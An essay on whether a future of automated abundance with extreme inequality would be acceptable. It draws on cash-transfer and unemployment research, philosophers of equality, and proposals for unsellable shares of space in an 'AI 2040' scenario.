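In rural Kenya, Johannes Haushofer and Jeremy Shapiro (2016) randomly gave about 500 poor households either $404 or $1,525, adjusted for local prices. Nine months after the payments began, recipients were consuming about 22% more than households that got nothing. Their life satisfaction was 0.17 standard deviations higher than that of neighbours who were not paid, and their stress was 0.26 lower. Stevenson's slope predicts that 22% more consumption would raise life satisfaction by only 0.07, so money seems to have helped these households at least as much as the surveys imply.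 Some of the difference in life satisfaction may have come from the neighbours' disappointment.

The benefit lasts beyond the initial excitement. Joel McGuire and colleagues (2022) pooled 45 studies of cash transfers in poorer countries, covering about 117,000 people. After an average of two years, the money had improved wellbeing and mental health by 0.10 standard deviations. This is a small effect, but most of the payments were small too.

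Results in the United States were more disappointing. Sam Altman helped fund a trial in which 1,000 people with low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. Sarah Miller and colleagues (2024) found that stress fell and mental health improved in the first year, but these gains had disappeared by the second. Marinescu cites this trial as evidence that extra income doesn't necessarily raise wellbeing in the long run. However, recipients knew the payments would stop, which may have limited the benefit. Swedish lottery winners, who could keep their money, were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later.

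Ryan Dwyer and Elizabeth Dunn (2022) studied 200 people who each received $10,000 in a giveaway funded by two wealthy donors. Recipients in Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya gained three times as much happiness as those in four rich countries. The researchers recruited participants on Twitter, so probably few of them were living on $3 a day. Under the logarithmic relation, people that poor would have gained even more.

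### Losing a job without losing the money

Losing a job can raise a person's risk of death. Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter (2009) matched the employment records of workers in Pennsylvania to death records. Men with long service who lost their jobs in mass layoffs had death rates 50% to 100% higher than expected in the following year. These men also lost a large part of their earnings, so the result doesn't show how much of the harm came from losing work itself.

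Evidence from Germany suggests that a good deal of the pain of unemployment comes from being expected to work. Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann (1998) followed the same men in and out of work and found that unemployment lowered their life satisfaction by much more than their lost income could explain. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) looked at unemployed Germans who reached retirement. Their days changed little, since they had no job before or after, but they became considerably more satisfied with their lives. The most likely reason is that nobody expects a pensioner to have a job. If so, part of the pain of unemployment would disappear in a world where hardly anyone worked.

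The effect of retirement also depends on the job people leave. Ayse Yemiscigil and colleagues (2021) studied more than 8,000 older Americans. They used the ages at which people qualify for a public pension to separate the effect of retiring from the reasons people retire. On average, retirement increased people's sense of purpose, and most of the increase came from poorer people who had disliked their jobs.

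The jobs open to the world's poorest are often worse than those. Christopher Blattman and Stefan Dercon (2018) randomly offered factory jobs to some of nearly 1,000 applicants in Ethiopia. The jobs paid no more than informal work and damaged some workers' health. About three quarters of the people who took them left within a year.

But poor people can value work for its own sake. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, who had little to do and were mostly barred from working. For two months, one group had a simple paid job, a second received the same money without a job, and a third received neither. The job improved mental wellbeing much more than the money alone, and 66% of those who had worked were willing to work another week without pay. This is the best evidence against the idea that only professionals would miss work. However,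 the refugees had also lost their homes, land and most of their ordinary roles, whereas a villager with a dividend would still have a family, a garden and neighbours to help.

### A farm labourer and a radiologist

Clark, Flèche and colleagues estimate in *The Origins of Happiness* (2018) that being unemployed lowers life satisfaction in Britain by about 0.7 points on a ten-point scale, apart from the effect of lost income. A farm labourer who went from $3 a day to $100,000 a year would gain about 3.5 points by Stevenson's slope. If he also lost his job to machines and missed it as much as a British worker would, he would still be nearly three points better off. He would be slightly better off even if the true effect of income were only a quarter of what the slope predicts.

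A radiologist who earned $400,000 and now lived on the same $100,000 would lose about one point from the fall in income and another 0.7 from losing her job. She might also lose more than the average worker, since she spent years training for work that gave her status and that she may have loved. If her income instead rose tenfold, the slope predicts that she would be happier, but there is hardly any data on incomes that high.

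The evidence therefore supports the optimistic case much better for people who start out poor than for affluent workers who lose careers. That conclusion depends on the labourer receiving the dividend when his work disappears. If it came decades later, as higher wages did after Engels' pause, he would lose his income along with his job and might die before the dividend arrived.

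## If the poorest were rich, would extreme inequality still matter?

In one hypothetical world, everyone has $200,000 a year. In another, 8.3 billion people have $300,000 a year each, and ten others have a billion times as much, or $300 trillion each. Each of the ten receives more than the whole world produces today, and together they receive more than everyone else combined. But the worst-off person in this unequal world has three times the affluent benchmark, and 50% more than anyone in the equal world. Anyone who objects to the unequal world needs a reason other than poverty.

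### Four philosophers on the two worlds

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt would probably accept both worlds. In *On Inequality*, Frankfurt (2015) argues that economic equality has no moral importance in itself, and that what matters is that each person has enough. In a 1987 essay, he wrote that once everyone had enough, it would be of "no moral consequence" whether some had more. In the book he says only that it would be of "no special or deliberate concern", which leaves more room to worry about what rich people do with their money.

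People sometimes resent having less because it suggests that someone has disrespected them. According to a review of *On Inequality*, Frankfurt thinks this complaint is different from a complaint about inequality itself, and that confusing the two leads people to exaggerate the importance of equality. If a government paid one town $300,000 a person and forgot the next town, where people had $200,000 each, people in the second town could fairly complain that it had ignored them. On Frankfurt's view, they could not also complain about having $100,000 less.

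The weak point in his view is what counts as enough. A large income in 1900 couldn't buy penicillin, and nobody thought it inadequate for that reason. But if the ten richest people could buy another 500 years of life and nobody else could, $300,000 might no longer seem like enough.

Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, separates two ideas that people often confuse. Some people think it is bad in itself that anyone is worse off than anyone else. They can still prefer the unequal world if they also care about how well people live, but they have to say that it is worse in one respect. Suppose a disaster destroys the ten fortunes and benefits no one. These egalitarians must call the disaster an improvement in one way. Parfit calls this the levelling-down objection.

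The philosopher Larry Temkin accepts this consequence. He thinks a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is, though he wouldn't blind anybody, because equality isn't all that matters. Parfit (2012) replies that a theory can reach the correct overall verdict and still be wrong about which facts make an outcome better.

Parfit's alternative is the priority view, which holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. He compares this to people high on a mountain, who find it hard to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody lived below them. On this view, the unequal world is better because everyone in it has more.

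But the priority view still allows taxing the ten fortunes. A tenth of one of these incomes is $30 trillion, enough to pay everyone else about $3,600 a year, and the money would almost certainly do more good in their hands. The levelling-down objection isn't an argument against sharing, because it applies only when nobody gains from what the rich lose.

The difference principle in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) permits an inequality only if it makes the worst-off better off than they would otherwise be. If the two worlds were the only options, the principle would favour the unequal one. But the unequal world produces enough to give everyone about $661,000. If the ten owners would keep investing even with only $1 trillion a year each, the rest of their income could more than double what the poorest receive, and the principle would forbid the owners to keep it.

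Rawls also put equal basic liberties ahead of income, so making the poorest richer couldn't compensate for losing those liberties. He wanted equally able and motivated citizens to have roughly the same chance of influencing politics, whatever their wealth. Someone with an income of $300 trillion a year would receive as much in about half an hour as all sides spent on the 2024 American federal elections. Unless the law kept that money out of politics, Rawls would have to reject the unequal world, even though its poorest members are richer.

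In *What Is the Point of Equality?*, Anderson (1999) argues that equality is about how people stand in relation to one another. Egalitarian movements fought slavery, caste and other systems in which some people could command or exclude others. Once everyone can take part in society as an equal, she writes, further income gaps "do not seem so troubling in themselves." How much inequality is acceptable then depends partly on how easily rich people can turn money into political influence and social rank. She considers the difference principle too demanding because it could require large sacrifices from people just above the bottom for tiny gains to those at the very bottom.

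On Anderson's view, therefore, we can't rank the two worlds by income alone. Suppose the ten owners pay everyone's $300,000 as a gift they can stop. A woman who criticised one of them could lose her income, so she would be at his mercy despite being rich. If a court would enforce the payment whatever she said, she would have the same income and be much freer. Scott Alexander's suggestion that a billionaire might give everyone a moon is less reassuring if the billionaire can take the moons back.

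Part of Anderson's argument would be hard to apply after full automation, because it rests on people working together. Executives can close deals only because other people answer the phones, so they owe those people something. If machines answered the phones, people would have to base their claims on being citizens. A farmer in Malawi isn't a citizen of the countries that own most of the machines. Anderson recognises duties to relieve famine and disease everywhere, but those duties could end long before the farmer had $300,000 a year.

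### Who deserves a galaxy?

Parfit also discusses how to divide wealth that nobody made. If manna falls from the sky and more lands on some people than on others, he thinks the lucky ones have little claim to keep the extra. Galaxies would be a windfall of this kind. Since the epilogue of *AI 2040* lets people sell their claims to galaxies, those who were already rich when advanced AI arrived could end up with most of the galaxies, and it would be hard to argue that they had earned them.

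It doesn't follow that everyone should get an equal share. Parfit points out that a utilitarian would also say the lucky have no special claim, but would give the manna to whoever would benefit most.

Distance could make the inequality less objectionable. Parfit imagines a world in which two halves of the population have never heard of each other, and people in one half are twice as well off as people in the other. Anyone who sees nothing wrong with this probably objects to how inequality affects people who live together, rather than to inequality itself. An owner who had moved a billion light-years away couldn't bribe politicians on Earth or buy up its beaches.

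### A bigger moon or a longer life

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says he thinks that once everyone is rich, having still more is mostly a matter of pride. He accepts that living next to someone with "a 20% bigger moon" might annoy some people for ever, but wealth is only one kind of status, and people such as Malala Yousafzai and Dolly Parton have other kinds. He notes that parents still name their daughters after St Veronica, who by tradition gave Jesus a cloth to wipe his face, while nobody remembers the richest olive merchant in Jerusalem that year. Very few people can be as famous as Veronica, so a better reason for hope is that people can also earn respect in a choir or a chess club, and there can be as many of those as anyone wants.

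A critic of the epilogue, writing on the forum LessWrong in July 2026, argues that inequality would affect more than people's pride. A tenth mansion adds little to the first nine, but another thousand years of life might be worth as much as the previous thousand. If people's minds eventually run on computers, they will need usable energy to keep thinking, and a thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much as one. Someone with one galaxy would then live roughly a thousandth as long as someone with a thousand.

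Wealth does little to extend life today, since even the richest person can't buy a treatment that nobody has invented. Raj Chetty and colleagues (2016) matched American tax records with death records and found that the richest 1% of men could expect to live to about 87 and the poorest 1% to about 73. That is a difference of about a fifth, though their incomes differed more than a hundredfold. Part of the gap in lifespan is due to other things, such as smoking and illnesses that stop people from earning.

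A new treatment could make the gap much wider long before anyone settled a galaxy. If slowing a person's ageing cost $1 million a year, people with incomes of $300,000 would die of old age while richer people lived on. Something similar happened with HIV drugs, the best of which cost more than $10,000 a year in 2000, far more than most patients in Africa could pay. The Indian company Cipla offered a version for $350 a year in 2001, but millions of people still waited years for treatment. A government could close this kind of gap by paying for the treatment or licensing cheap copies, without making everyone's wealth equal.

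The thousandfold gap would arise only if energy were what limited people's lives. A mind with a stock of energy E that uses P each year can run for E/P years, so a thousand times the energy lasts a thousand times as long. But fusing the hydrogen in even one galaxy like the Milky Way could power a mind that uses 20 watts, about as much as a human brain, for roughly 10^47 years. The universe is about 10^10 years old.

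Matter might run out first. Some theories predict that protons, and therefore all ordinary matter, slowly decay, and experiments show only that this would take more than 10^34 years on average. If half of everyone's matter disappeared in each period of some fixed length, a thousand times as much matter would last only ten periods longer, because halving 1,000 ten times leaves about 1. Reducing one galaxy to a kilogram would take about 137 halvings, so the owner of a thousand galaxies would last only about 7% longer than the owner of one.

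The richer owner could still use the extra energy to think faster or run a larger mind, and so fit more experience into the same time. The critic's premise is therefore more plausible as a claim about how much people could experience than about how long they would live.

Philosophers disagree about how much the extra years would be worth. Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that an endless life would eventually become unbearably boring. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued that people have reason to care about their future selves because of links such as memories and intentions, which weaken over time. If he was right, a person today has little personal stake in whether a distant successor lives for 10^47 or 10^50 years. But someone who is happy and still has plans loses something by dying at any age. The lifespan argument is a good reason to care who gets the first treatments for ageing,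 but a much weaker reason to think that one galaxy isn't enough.

### How much do people mind having less than others?

Many people say they would give up income to earn more than others. Sara Solnick and David Hemenway (1998) asked 257 people at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between earning $50,000 a year where others earned $25,000 and earning $100,000 where others earned $200,000. With prices the same in both cases, about half chose the smaller income. Far fewer chose less holiday time in order to have more than others. People may therefore be less competitive about time than about money, which would make long lives easier to share without resentment.

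Surveys about real incomes suggest the same thing. Erzo Luttmer (2005) studied about 10,000 Americans and found that a rise in their neighbours' earnings was associated with about as large a drop in happiness as an equal fall in their own income. The effect was strongest among people who socialised with their neighbours. But relative income can't be all that matters. If Luttmer's finding held everywhere, growth that raised all incomes together would make nobody happier, yet people in richer countries are more satisfied with their lives.

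Knowing other people's incomes also affects how happy people are. In 2001, Norwegian newspapers put everyone's tax records online, where people could easily look up their neighbours. Ricardo Perez-Truglia (2020) found that the gap in happiness between richer and poorer Norwegians then grew by 29%.

People seem to compare themselves mainly with those close to them. Cullen and Perez-Truglia (2022) told employees at a large Asian bank what others there earned. Employees worked less when they learned that their peers earned more than they had thought, but slightly more when they learned this about their managers. In the unequal world, nearly everyone has the same income as their neighbours, and the ten giants are remote. That might hurt less than living in an ordinary town where some families have three times as much as others. But the bank's employees could hope to become managers, unlike people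 in a world of fixed ranks.

Rank may affect health too. Michael Marmot and colleagues (1984) followed male civil servants in London for ten years and found that men in the lowest grade died at about three times the rate of men in the highest. None of them was destitute, and smoking explained only part of the difference. But men in low grades also had less control over their work, and some may have had poor health before they joined, so the result is limited evidence about a society in which hardly anyone has a boss.

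These effects could easily matter in a choice between the two worlds. By the slope Betsey Stevenson uses, going from $200,000 to $300,000 adds only about 0.3 points to life satisfaction on a ten-point scale, and a modest dislike of living beneath the ten giants could cancel that. For someone who now lives on $3 a day, however, the same slope predicts a gain of about four points in either world. That person already ranks very low in a world with billionaires, so resentment of the rich is unlikely to cancel much of the gain.

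### Power, beaches and a reason to race

The rich could also use their power to abolish the floor. It costs $2,490 trillion a year in the unequal world, so if the ten owners were paying for it, each could nearly double their income by ending it. They would have less financial reason to do so as the world grew richer, and would gain almost nothing once the floor took less than 1% of output. They might still cut off people who opposed them.

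They could do this without a coup, by paying for laws that added a fee one year and a new condition the next. Alexander says rule by a few owners threatens democracy and freedom more than it threatens to make anyone poor. Those dangers are hard to separate for people who live on public payments, because their votes may be the main thing protecting their income.

Ordinary people would face less competition for scarce places in this world than in one where a tenth of the population was ten times richer than they were. Ten people can occupy only so many beaches, and everyone else would compete on equal terms for the rest. The ten could still cause serious harm by buying most of the world's land and renting it out, but a government could prevent this with a limit on landholdings or a right of public access, without equalising incomes.

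A further objection, from the critic of the epilogue, is that people will try to get rich before advanced AI arrives if they expect their wealth at that point to fix their rank for ever. They may take reckless bets and oppose safety measures that delay their gains. The plan's reward for altruists wouldn't help much, because people would look for the easiest way to appear altruistic. According to the critic, the AI Futures Project sees a related danger, that people who expect to divide the future by bargaining power will spend the crucial years competing for position.

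Some well-off people in Silicon Valley do have this fear, but nobody seems to have measured whether it makes them less careful. Alexander points out that they don't need a job at an AI company to benefit from the industry's growth, since anyone can buy shares in Google, or in Amazon and Microsoft, which have stakes in other AI companies. That advice is useful to people with savings, but it does nothing to slow a company or government that is racing for power rather than money.

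The critic also worries that people will drop the second half of "a permanent underclass is fine if everyone is rich" as they repeat it, and that politicians will hear only the first. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project similarly feared that policymakers in Washington would find the galaxies too strange, so it moved them out of the main text. The critic would still gladly take the future in *AI 2040* over nearly all the likely alternatives, and objects only to treating its inequality as acceptable.

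### Shares that nobody can sell

The critic proposes giving everyone a share of space that they can never sell, lease for a thousand years or borrow against. Post-Soviet Russia illustrates the danger of letting people sell. From October 1992, the government gave nearly all of Russia's 148 million citizens a voucher they could exchange for shares in state companies or sell for cash. Inflation had destroyed many families' savings, and many people sold their vouchers. Maxim Boycko, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny (1993) calculated that, at voucher-auction prices, all of Russian industry was worth less than $12 billion, or about $80 per citizen.

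A ban on selling vouchers would not have prevented all the concentration that followed. Several of the largest fortunes came from a separate scheme in 1995, in which the government borrowed from a few banks and let them take control of major oil and metals companies cheaply. Russia is good evidence that poor people sell too early in a crisis, and also evidence that officials can give away what the public still owns.

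Alaska has tried shares that people can't sell. In 1971, Congress settled Native land claims by giving land and money to new corporations owned by Alaska Natives. It banned the shareholders from selling their shares for 20 years, and later extended the ban until a corporation's shareholders vote to end it. The ban has kept ownership among Native families. But children born after the settlement didn't automatically get shares, and many had to wait to inherit them. Equal shares in space would have the same problem within a generation.

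The case for free sale is clearest for someone old and poor. By the estimates given earlier, an equal share of the galaxies might sell for $120,000 to $12 million in 2040. A 70-year-old living on $3 a day would probably be much better off with the money than with two galaxies she would never see. A ban on selling would protect her descendants at her expense. The buyer might also have a use for the galaxies, in which case both would gain.

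The critic replies that nobody may sell themselves into slavery either. Anderson argues that such a ban need not treat people as incapable of deciding for themselves, because other people have a duty not to enslave anyone, and the victim's consent doesn't cancel it. But she applies this only to what people need to live as free equals. That might justify a ban on selling one's basic income, or a share large enough to guarantee it, but it would leave people free to sell the rest.

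A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the post that announced the scenario, doubts that many people would sell, because if everyone received a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. This is reassuring only if sellers demand a high price. At the low estimate of $250 a galaxy, a few very rich people could buy most of the galaxies. Persuasive AI, which *On Owning Galaxies* warns about, could make such cheap sales more likely.

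Any ban on selling galaxies would also need to cover deals that amount to a sale. The critic would let people mine their galaxies and send the output home, but anyone who sold a billion years of that output in advance would effectively be selling the galaxy.

### Leaving most of space for later

The critic also proposes dividing up only the nearest 1,000 light-years now and letting later generations decide who gets each more distant shell. Stars in the Milky Way lie mostly in a flat disc, so a circle ten times as wide contains about a hundred times as many. The first round would therefore settle the ownership of only about 1% of the stars within 10,000 light-years. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* similarly recommends delaying decisions about space and making new systems of global government explicitly temporary.

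We would lose little by waiting. The universe is expanding, so some galaxies move permanently out of reach each year, but Toby Ord estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) that the yearly loss is only about one five-billionth of the galaxies we could reach. A delay of 1,000 years would lose about one five-millionth.

Later rounds would give people new ways to cheat. People might copy themselves before each round to claim more shares. The critic suggests counting all of a person's copies as one claimant, but someone could still raise many children, or create many new minds, loyal to them. People who got rich in one round could also try to write the rules for the next.

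Protecting property also conflicts with keeping decisions open. Forethought quotes a suggestion from *AI 2040*'s supplement on space that every probe sent to another star should carry a "nightwatchman" AI to stop settlers from taking what belongs to others. Such a system could protect a poor person's galaxy from a rich neighbour for billions of years, but it would protect an unfair division just as well. Before launching the first probe, people would therefore need to agree on how the system's rules could be changed.
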